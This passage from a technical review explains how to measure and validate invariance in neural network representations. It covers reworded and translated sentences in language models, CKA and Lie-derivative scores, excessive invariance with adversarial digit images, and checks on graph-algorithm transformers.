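where a(Δ) lists how far an edit moves the representation along each direction, and R is the average of ‖a(Δ)‖² over rewordings of the same original sentence. A ratio above 1 means that the directions respond more to changes of meaning than to rewording. In the museum example, the two units together give 10/10 = 1, and the first unit alone gives 9.

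Across seven language models, random directions gave ratios of 0.57 to 0.86. Because random directions roughly preserve relative distances, this suggests that a typical rewording moved the representation farther than a typical change of meaning did. The shared learned directions gave ratios of 1.05 to 2.05. Without the penalty on rewording, the ratio for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 1.63 to 0.73, although the directions then reconstructed changes of meaning slightly better. Sparse features trained only for reconstruction, as in a sparse autoencoder, therefore do not necessarily ignore wording.

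The overall ratio hides large differences between kinds of edit:

| What the edit changes | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-MoE-16B |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Attribute | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Relation | 1.35 | 0.81 |
| Quantity | 1.52 | 0.91 |
| Intent | 1.57 | 0.84 |
| Time | 2.32 | 1.46 |
| Negation | 3.80 | 1.69 |
| All edits | 1.88 | 1.05 |

Even the learned directions responded less to entity changes, such as replacing dolphins with whales, than to rewording. Ahtesham and Zhong suggest that such substitutions resemble ordinary variation in vocabulary. They say negation scored high because it changes a logical relation while leaving most of the sentence intact. But a direction that only detected words like "not" could also score well. Rewordings that add "not" but keep the meaning, such as "not closed" for "open", could test for this.

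A high ratio can also come from directions that capture almost nothing. In one variant, where the directions varied from sentence to sentence, the ratio for Llama rose to 36, but the error in reconstructing a change of meaning was 98 percent of the size of the change. The error was 73 percent with the ordinary shared directions, so even these missed much of what changed. The ratio should therefore always be reported with the reconstruction error.

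### Rewordings left out of training

A direction trained on particular styles of rewording could be invariant only to those styles. To test for this, Ahtesham and Zhong trained new directions on six of their eight styles and tested them on the other two. They define transfer as the ratio on the omitted styles divided by the ratio on the training styles. The table gives the range of transfer across the seven models and both versions of the method.

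| Styles left out | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Question and passive | 1.06–1.43 |
| Casual and technical | 0.81–0.93 |
| Simplified and verbose | 0.60–0.69 |

The ratio on the omitted styles stayed above 1 in every model, and its lowest value was 1.13. For simplified and verbose sentences, however, it was well below the ratio for the training styles (1.88 versus 3.01 in Llama, for example), possibly because these edits may not fully preserve the meaning. Simplifying a sentence removes details, and making it verbose may add some. Verbose rewordings also tend to move the representation farther than most other styles do.

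The researchers also withheld 284 of the 1,400 original sentences, along with all their edits. The ratio on this withheld set stayed above 1 in six models but fell to 0.96 in DeepSeek, or 0.94 with the adjusted strengths.

The ratio also depended on which model wrote the edits. Llama's ratio was 1.74 on edits written by Mistral and 5.06 on edits written by Qwen. The directions trained on Qwen's edits scored only 2.33 on Mistral's. On a separate set of 210 edits, random directions scored 1.54 in the Mistral model, and the shared learned directions scored 1.68. Comparing a ratio with that of random directions on the same edits is therefore more informative than checking whether it exceeds 1.

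A nearest-neighbor search is a simpler way to measure invariance, much like the nearest-picture test for shifted photographs. Ahtesham and Zhong checked whether the original sentence closest to a rewording was the right one out of 1,400. With Llama's full representation, the search found the right original for 42 percent of rewordings overall, 70 percent of formal ones and 26 percent of verbose ones. With the 256 learned directions, it found the right original for 40 percent overall, compared with 29 percent for 256 principal components.

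### When outputs and internal states disagree

Similar internal states do not guarantee similar answers. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked Llama-3.2-3B to count the word "apple" in a list that repeated it ten times, and varied the wording of the instruction. Venkatesh estimated the model's internal count with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer. The table gives the highest-ranked number just before layer 26 and the final answer.

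| Instruction | Number before layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" version | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" version | 8 | 10 |
| List placed first | 8 | 8 |
| Simple version | 8 | 8 |

The first two instructions gave the same internal number but different answers, so testing only the internal number would have missed the failure in the first. The second and third gave the same answer from different internal numbers, a difference that testing only the outputs would have missed.

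The highest-ranked number only summarizes the internal state. Since the first two answers differed, some difference in wording must have remained, either in the last token's representation or in those of earlier tokens, which later layers can still use.

Under the original wording, one block of layer 26 changed the leading number from 10 to 14. When Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average from prompts with different words, the answer became 11, so the block contributed to the error but did not fully explain it. Under the "how many" wording, the same block pushed toward 14 less strongly, and the model still answered correctly. These results come from one prompt per wording.

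Venkatesh also trained linear models to predict the count from each layer's activations, using prompts with the original wording and lists of different lengths. These models remained accurate up to the last layer. But longer lists also make the prompt longer, so the models may have relied on prompt length instead of a count.

Wording can also matter at some depths and not at others. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured how an instruction changes a model's representation of the material that it applies to. They gave Llama-3-8B 1,920 short stories, first with a question about the topic and then with one about the emotion, and fitted maps from the first set of representations to the second. Next they fitted maps using three rewordings of the emotion question, and tested how well these maps predicted the representations under its original wording.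 The score was

R² = 1 − ‖B − f(A)‖² / ‖B − A‖²,

where A and B are the representations under the topic question and the original emotion question, and f is the map fitted with a reworded question. If the wording has no effect, f should score as well as a map fitted with the original question.

In Llama-3-8B, the two kinds of map scored almost equally in all but the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model that answered questions about the scene and artistic style of pictures, the scores were close mainly in the deeper layers. So the effect of an instruction became largely independent of its wording in both models, but at an earlier layer in Llama-3-8B.

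The score is harder to interpret for the early layers. Changing the question altered their activations very little, so the denominator is small and even slight differences between wordings can lower the score considerably. Because the score averages over many stories, a high value does not rule out an occasional failure like the one in the counting study.

### Features shared across languages

Translation can replace every word of a sentence while keeping its meaning, so it is a demanding test of invariance to wording. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. They compared paragraphs on many topics with their French and Chinese translations and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. Their score for two versions was

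overlap = number of features active in both / number active in at least one.

For example, if 100 features are active in the English version, 100 in the French version and 50 in both, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33.

Some features are active in almost any text, so the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Relative to this baseline, translations shared more features in the middle layers than near the input or output. The overlap was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

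However, unrelated paragraphs are an easy comparison because a paragraph and its translation share their topic, names and numbers as well as their exact meaning. Any of these could account for the common features. A stricter comparison would use a French paragraph that covers the same topic but contradicts the English one.

The same feature might also be active in two languages but have a different effect in each. To test this, the researchers changed features while the model completed a sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. They suppressed the features for opposites and added synonym features taken from an English prompt. With a strong enough change, the model gave a synonym in the language of the sentence, so the English features had the same function in all three languages. This is stronger evidence of a shared feature than overlap in activation alone, although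 it comes from one simple task.

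## Checking a score and judging what it shows

A formula for invariance can rank networks in the wrong order even if it looks sensible. The best check is to apply it to cases where the right answer is already known.

### Networks with a known answer

A network whose architecture guarantees an invariance should get a perfect score, apart from small interpolation errors. If it doesn't, the score rests on a wrong assumption. Scoring an untrained network shows how much of a score comes from the architecture alone, and whether the measure gives high scores to responses that barely change with any input. Pairing each original with the transformed copy of a different input gives the chance baseline, and a score of 0.9 is weak evidence of invariance if these random pairs get 0.85.

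Schlesinger and colleagues made the first two checks on three scores: the local equivariance error (LEE), which is based on the Lie derivative, the symmetry variance from LieGG, and 1 − CKA. Using sets of points in the plane, they compared a network with exact rotation equivariance to ordinary fully connected networks. In every column, lower values mean more equivariance.

| Network | LEE | LieGG | 1 − CKA |
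|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Trained on rotated data | 0.37 | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| Trained without rotated data | 0.64 | 0.068 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.170 | 0.460 |

LieGG and CKA ranked the four networks in the expected order. LEE ranked the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained one first, for two separate reasons.

The exactly equivariant network did badly because LEE was calculated as if the output should stay the same when the input rotates. If the output consists of vectors that rotate with the input, a vector of length 5 changes at a rate of 5 per radian. This version of LEE divides that rate by the size of the output, which gives 5/5 = 1, the value in the table. Calculating the Lie derivative with the correct rule, that the output rotates with the input, would give an error of zero.

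The untrained network did well because its output hardly changed with any change in the input. The size of its gradient was 0.008, compared with about 6 for the others. Suppose a network outputs 10 + 0.01 · x1. Rotating the point (0, 1) changes the output at a rate of 0.01, and dividing by 10 gives an error of 0.001. But replacing the point with a different one changes the output just as little. Dividing by the size of the output corrects for rescaling but does not remove a large constant. CKA subtracts the average representation first, which removes the constant. LieGG divides by the output's strongest response to any transformation it considers, which is also tiny when the network's output is nearly constant.

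Networks that are equivariant only to certain rotations allow a finer test of a score, because a good score should reach zero at those angles and rise between them. Schlesinger and colleagues rotated images in half-degree steps and found that CKA's error followed this pattern. LEE did not reach zero for any of the networks, including one built to be equivariant to every rotation.

Schlesinger and colleagues propose CKA for this purpose, so they were comparing their own method with its rivals. Their test networks have features that rotate, which violates the assumptions behind LEE but satisfies those behind CKA. CKA would have looked worse on networks that stretch their features. The comparison is more credible because they report several failures of CKA, but no group without a method of its own has repeated it yet.

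### Failures of the other scores

LieGG measures only invariance, so its symmetry variance was 0.00003 for a single output that did not change under rotation, but 0.44 for 128 outputs that rotated exactly with the input. Its perfect result in the table above presumably comes from an invariant output, so the three columns may not all describe the same part of the network.

When rotation also mixes the channels, *SEIS* gives a low equivariance score, as if the information had been lost. Schlesinger and colleagues confirmed this weakness, and their test also provides a useful baseline, since two sets of unrelated images scored 0.14 for equivariance and 0.08 for invariance. *SEIS* used random activations as its baseline and got scores near zero, but unrelated photographs have more in common than random numbers do. In the vision transformer tested in *SEIS*, the invariance score never rose above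 about 0.06. That score isn't directly comparable with the 0.08 because they come from different networks, but a score that low needs a baseline from the same network before it counts as evidence of any invariance.

Another test added squared values to an exactly equivariant representation. Real networks often compute squares, for example to find a vector's length. The representations of the original and the copy could still be computed from each other, but not by a linear map. The best linear fit left an error of about 0.7, compared with 1 for unrelated data. Linear CKA was 0.74, far above the 0.007 for a filter that was not equivariant. CKA failed here too under the rule that any score below 1 rules out exact equivariance. Its score was informative only when compared with the other filter's.

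CKA also failed to detect aliasing. When Schlesinger and colleagues kept only some positions of a feature map, the true equivariance error rose by 62 percent, but CKA hardly changed. Random pairs scored about 0.07, so CKA did not give every pair a high score. The problem was that it stayed between 0.998 and 1 across the whole experiment, while the true error ranged from 0 to 0.236.

### Known weaknesses of CKA

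CKA depends on how many units represent the same thing. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists unequal scaling, duplicated features and redundant features among the differences that can lower it even when two representations match in every other way. Suppose a layer holds two uncorrelated numbers of equal variance, x1 and x2, and a transformation swaps them. CKA between the layer's representations before and after the swap is 1. If the layer instead holds three copies of x1 and one of x2, CKA falls to 0.6, although the layer contains the same information.

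Noise can move CKA in either direction. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) works out what happens when strong random noise covers one of two otherwise identical representations. The simplest version of CKA then falls to at most about

√(k/P),

where k is the number of independent directions in the clean representation and P is the number of inputs. With 10 directions and 1,000 inputs, this limit is 0.1. With only 40 inputs it is 0.5, which could pass for moderate similarity. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), the same version of CKA rose when the researchers added noise or shuffled the pairs, even though this destroyed the real correspondence.

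The main cause is the upward bias from each input's similarity to itself. In noisy, high-dimensional data, these self-similarities are much larger than the other values, so any two tables look alike. The corrected version did not rise in the noise experiment, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the corrected value is near zero when two representations agree no more than they would by chance.

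This correction deals only with the sampling of inputs. Recording only some of a layer's units still biases the score, and *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* shows that this bias grows with the number of dimensions the representation actually uses. The simplest remedy in an artificial network is to record every unit.

Xiong and colleagues warn that correcting a score with an empirical zero point does not remove the bias from sampling too few inputs or units. Their alternative is to measure the distance between the two similarity tables, and they recommend resampling inputs and units together to estimate its uncertainty. But that estimate becomes unreliable when the distance is at or near zero, as it should be for a network that is exactly equivariant by a rotation or reflection of its features.

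The number of inputs matters even with a corrected estimate. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared different networks on ImageNet and found that linear CKA stabilized at about 10,000 images, while a version of CKA more sensitive to fine detail needed 30,000. Schlesinger and colleagues used 128 or 256 digits in their checks on interpolation and aliasing. Fewer images may be enough for digits because they vary less than photographs, and this can be tested by adding images until the value stops changing.

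### Retraining and changing the data

A score is hard to use if it changes every time someone retrains the network. Quiroga and colleagues trained 30 copies of a small convolutional network from different random weights and computed the average normalized variance of each layer. The curves for the 30 trained copies nearly matched one another, as did the curves for 30 untrained copies.

They also report a statistical test in which only a few p-values exceeded 0.1 percent, and they take the low values as a sign that the networks are alike. Low p-values are normally evidence that the networks differ, though a test on so many units can detect differences too small to matter. The small spread between the curves is better evidence of stability.

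The pattern across layers did change between handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and between rotations and shifts or changes of scale. One training run may therefore be enough to describe a small network of this kind, but the result applies only to that dataset and transformation. A claim such as "this architecture becomes invariant in its last two layers" needs tests on several datasets.

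The paper describes the pattern in untrained networks as different from that in trained networks in one place, and as quite similar in another. If the patterns are similar, much of the curve reflects the architecture and the images rather than what the network learned. Plotting the trained and untrained curves together would show how similar they are for any particular network.

### Ignoring changes that matter

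Even a sound score does not show that an invariance is desirable. A network has excessive invariance if it ignores changes that alter the correct answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an invertible network, which keeps all the information about an image until its final step. That step uses some of the network's output values as class scores and discards the rest.

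The researchers took the class scores from one image and the discarded numbers from another, then ran the network backward to find the image that has both. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. This worked for almost any pair of images. The network was about as accurate as a ResNet18. A gradient search also found images like this for an ordinary ResNet152.

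Their explanation concerns the usual training loss, cross-entropy. Let y be the correct label, s the class scores and n the discarded numbers. The information that an image x contains about its label divides into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s).

The second part is what n adds once s is known. Training increases the first part but doesn't force the network to use every available clue. Once a few clues predict the training labels, the network can discard the rest. A new classifier given only the discarded numbers was more accurate than the original.

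Jacobsen and colleagues therefore added a second classifier that tries to predict the label from n, and trained the main network to make that classifier fail. They tested this on digits with an added clue that revealed the class, either the position of a single bright pixel or the texture of the background. Every network had an error below 1 percent with the clues in place. The table gives the error, in percent, after they removed the pixel or assigned the textures at random.

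| Network and training | Pixel removed | Textures random |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, usual loss | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| Invertible, usual loss | 57.1 | 73.7 |
| Invertible, new loss | 34.7 | 60.0 |

The new loss helped but left large errors. The experiment also shows how a measurement of invariance can mislead. If someone rotated only the digit and left the bright pixel in place, a network that relied on the pixel would look perfectly invariant to rotation.

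### Robustness to small changes

Training a network to resist small changes to its input can make excessive invariance worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) reported this effect, and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) developed the argument.

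Suppose that a change of size 3 can turn an image of the digit 3 into a 5, while moving the digit sideways by one pixel counts as a change of size 6. Then no size limit works for both changes. A network that keeps its answer for every change up to size 2 may still fail when the digit moves, and one that keeps its answer up to size 6 must call the 5 a 3. A measure of size would avoid this problem only if it placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Finding such a measure is as hard as classification itself, because it could be used to classify any image by its nearest labeled neighbor.

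To test this, Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits to resemble the closest training image of a different class, while limiting how far each pixel could change on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people labeled the results. With a limit of 0.4, at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label for 37 of 100 automatically altered images, and for 88 percent of the images that one of the researchers altered by hand.

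The researchers then gave several networks the automatically altered images that people now labeled differently. With a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new label on 33 percent of them, and a network adversarially trained with the same limit agreed on none. These percentages come from small sets of images, but across a range of networks, those that had learned to resist larger changes agreed with people less often.

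One network came with a mathematical proof that, for 87 percent of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could stop it from giving the correct original label. The proof is valid, but it assumes that these changes never alter the correct answer. On the 100 automatically altered images, the network gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On the hand-altered images, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time.

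Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem because the dataset contains clean, centered digits and few images in between. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example of a misleading feature. It helps to identify an 8 in this dataset and is robust to large pixel changes, but it should be of little use for recognizing 8s in general.

Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training made the networks agree with people more often, though those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an ordinary network. Another possible remedy is to train on the altered images, but many of them still look like the original digit, so it is unclear how to label them. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) therefore compares retraining on labels chosen by ten people with retraining on labels assigned by the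 algorithm.

These results can hold alongside the finding that adversarial training makes metamers easier for people to recognize, although the two seem to conflict. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the metamer studies search for any input that matches a network's internal features, whereas their test checks whether the network's final answer changes when the input is altered within a fixed limit, so a network can improve on the first and get worse on the second. Their experiments cover only handwritten digits, the one vision task on which networks had become robust to large changes. For photographs they offer examples, such as replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple, which changes the pixels by no more in total than barely visible noise.

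### Choosing changes that should alter the answer

In the digit experiments, people had to judge whether the answer had changed. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, used a task where a program can make that judgment. Their networks receive a graph, which is a set of points joined by links with different weights. The networks must find the links that connect all the points with the lowest total weight.

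They made three kinds of change:

- Attaching a second graph by one new link never changes the answer for the original links, because no loop can pass through a single connection.
- Attaching a second graph by two links can create a loop that makes one of the original links unnecessary. They kept only the cases in which this happened.
- Lowering the weight of an unused link far enough brings it into the answer and removes another, without attaching anything.

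They then trained a transformer to ignore the first kind of change. Some versions learned from correctly labeled graphs with attachments, some were penalized for changing their answers, and some were trained both ways. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the network changed its answer for a relevant link. The first column should be 0 and the others 100.

| Training | One-link attachment | Two-link attachment | Weight change |
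|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.9 | 97.6 | 99.5 |
| Labeled attachments | 0.9 | 76.9 | 99.6 |
| Strong penalty | 0.5 | 66.0 | 99.5 |
| Both | 0.6 | 68.9 | 99.5 |

Accuracy on unaltered graphs hardly changed. Someone who tested selectivity only with the weight change would conclude that the training had improved invariance without reducing selectivity. The two-link attachment shows that the networks had partly learned to ignore attached graphs even when they mattered. The two attachments are not perfectly matched, since the links in the second kind also had lower weights, but the test was the same for all the networks.

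The task does not require this trade-off. Dong and Qin took the network with standard training and ran it separately on each block, a part of the graph that stays connected when any one point is removed. This eliminated the unwanted changes, and the network still responded to 98.1 percent of two-link attachments. Doing the same with the networks trained for invariance restored only a small part of their lost response, so most of the loss came from their learned weights.

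A selectivity test should use changes that resemble the ones a network has learned to ignore. For a network trained on rotated digits, telling a 6 from a 9 is a better test than telling a 6 from a 1.

### From a score to a mechanism

A score can show that a layer's response stays the same under rotation, but not how the network produces this invariance. Suppose four units detect a curve at four orientations, a quarter turn apart. An image gives them the activations 5, 1, 0 and 1, and rotating it by a quarter turn gives 1, 5, 1 and 0. A later unit that adds them outputs 7 both times. In another network, a unit that measures overall contrast also outputs 7 both times. The two units have the same invariance score for this image, but only the first depends on the curve.

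Circuit analysis studies such mechanisms directly, by working out what individual units detect and how the weights connect them. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), Olah and colleagues described families of units in InceptionV1 that detect the same feature, such as a curve, at different orientations. The weights between two such families can repeat one pattern, rotated for each orientation. A later unit that takes input from a whole family can respond to the feature at any orientation. Circuit analysis can therefore explain how an invariance arises, but it doesn't measure how complete the invariance is or how much of the network's behavior depends on it.

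One could connect the two approaches by first finding the map that best predicts the features of a rotated image from those of the original. If this map mostly reorders the units, it identifies likely families of rotated copies. One could then check whether the weights leading out of a family match. The strongest test is to switch off one member of the family and measure the invariance again. In the example, switching off the second curve detector leaves totals of 6 for the original image and 2 for the rotated one, so the invariance should fail at a predictable angle. If the invariance doesn't change, the network must be producing it some other way.

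Dong and Qin did something similar with larger parts of a network. When they joined a 64-point graph to a second one of the same size by a single link, the transformer changed at least one answer in 75.7 percent of cases. The rate was almost the same without the link, so the second graph itself caused the changes. They then prevented attention between different blocks of the graph without changing any weights. This reduced the rate to 11.1 percent and left accuracy the same, which suggests that most of the interference passed through that attention.

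Such experiments can also cause the failure they are meant to explain. On small graphs, blocking attention raised the share of unwanted changes from 0.9 to 2.0 percent, probably because the network had learned to compute its answers with that attention in place. A score change after an intervention is more convincing if the network's accuracy and response to relevant changes stay the same.

### What to report

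A report of an invariance measurement should state:

- the network, the layer, and whether the activations come from before or after the activation function
- the transformation, its range, and how the program handles edges and interpolation
- the test inputs, how many there were, and whether adding more changes the result
- the exact formula, including the yardstick, any correction for bias, and how the output should transform
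- the scores of an untrained network, of randomly paired inputs and, if one exists, of a network with guaranteed invariance
- the response to changes of a similar kind that should alter the answer
- the variation between retrained networks and between datasets
- any intervention that supports a claim about the mechanism
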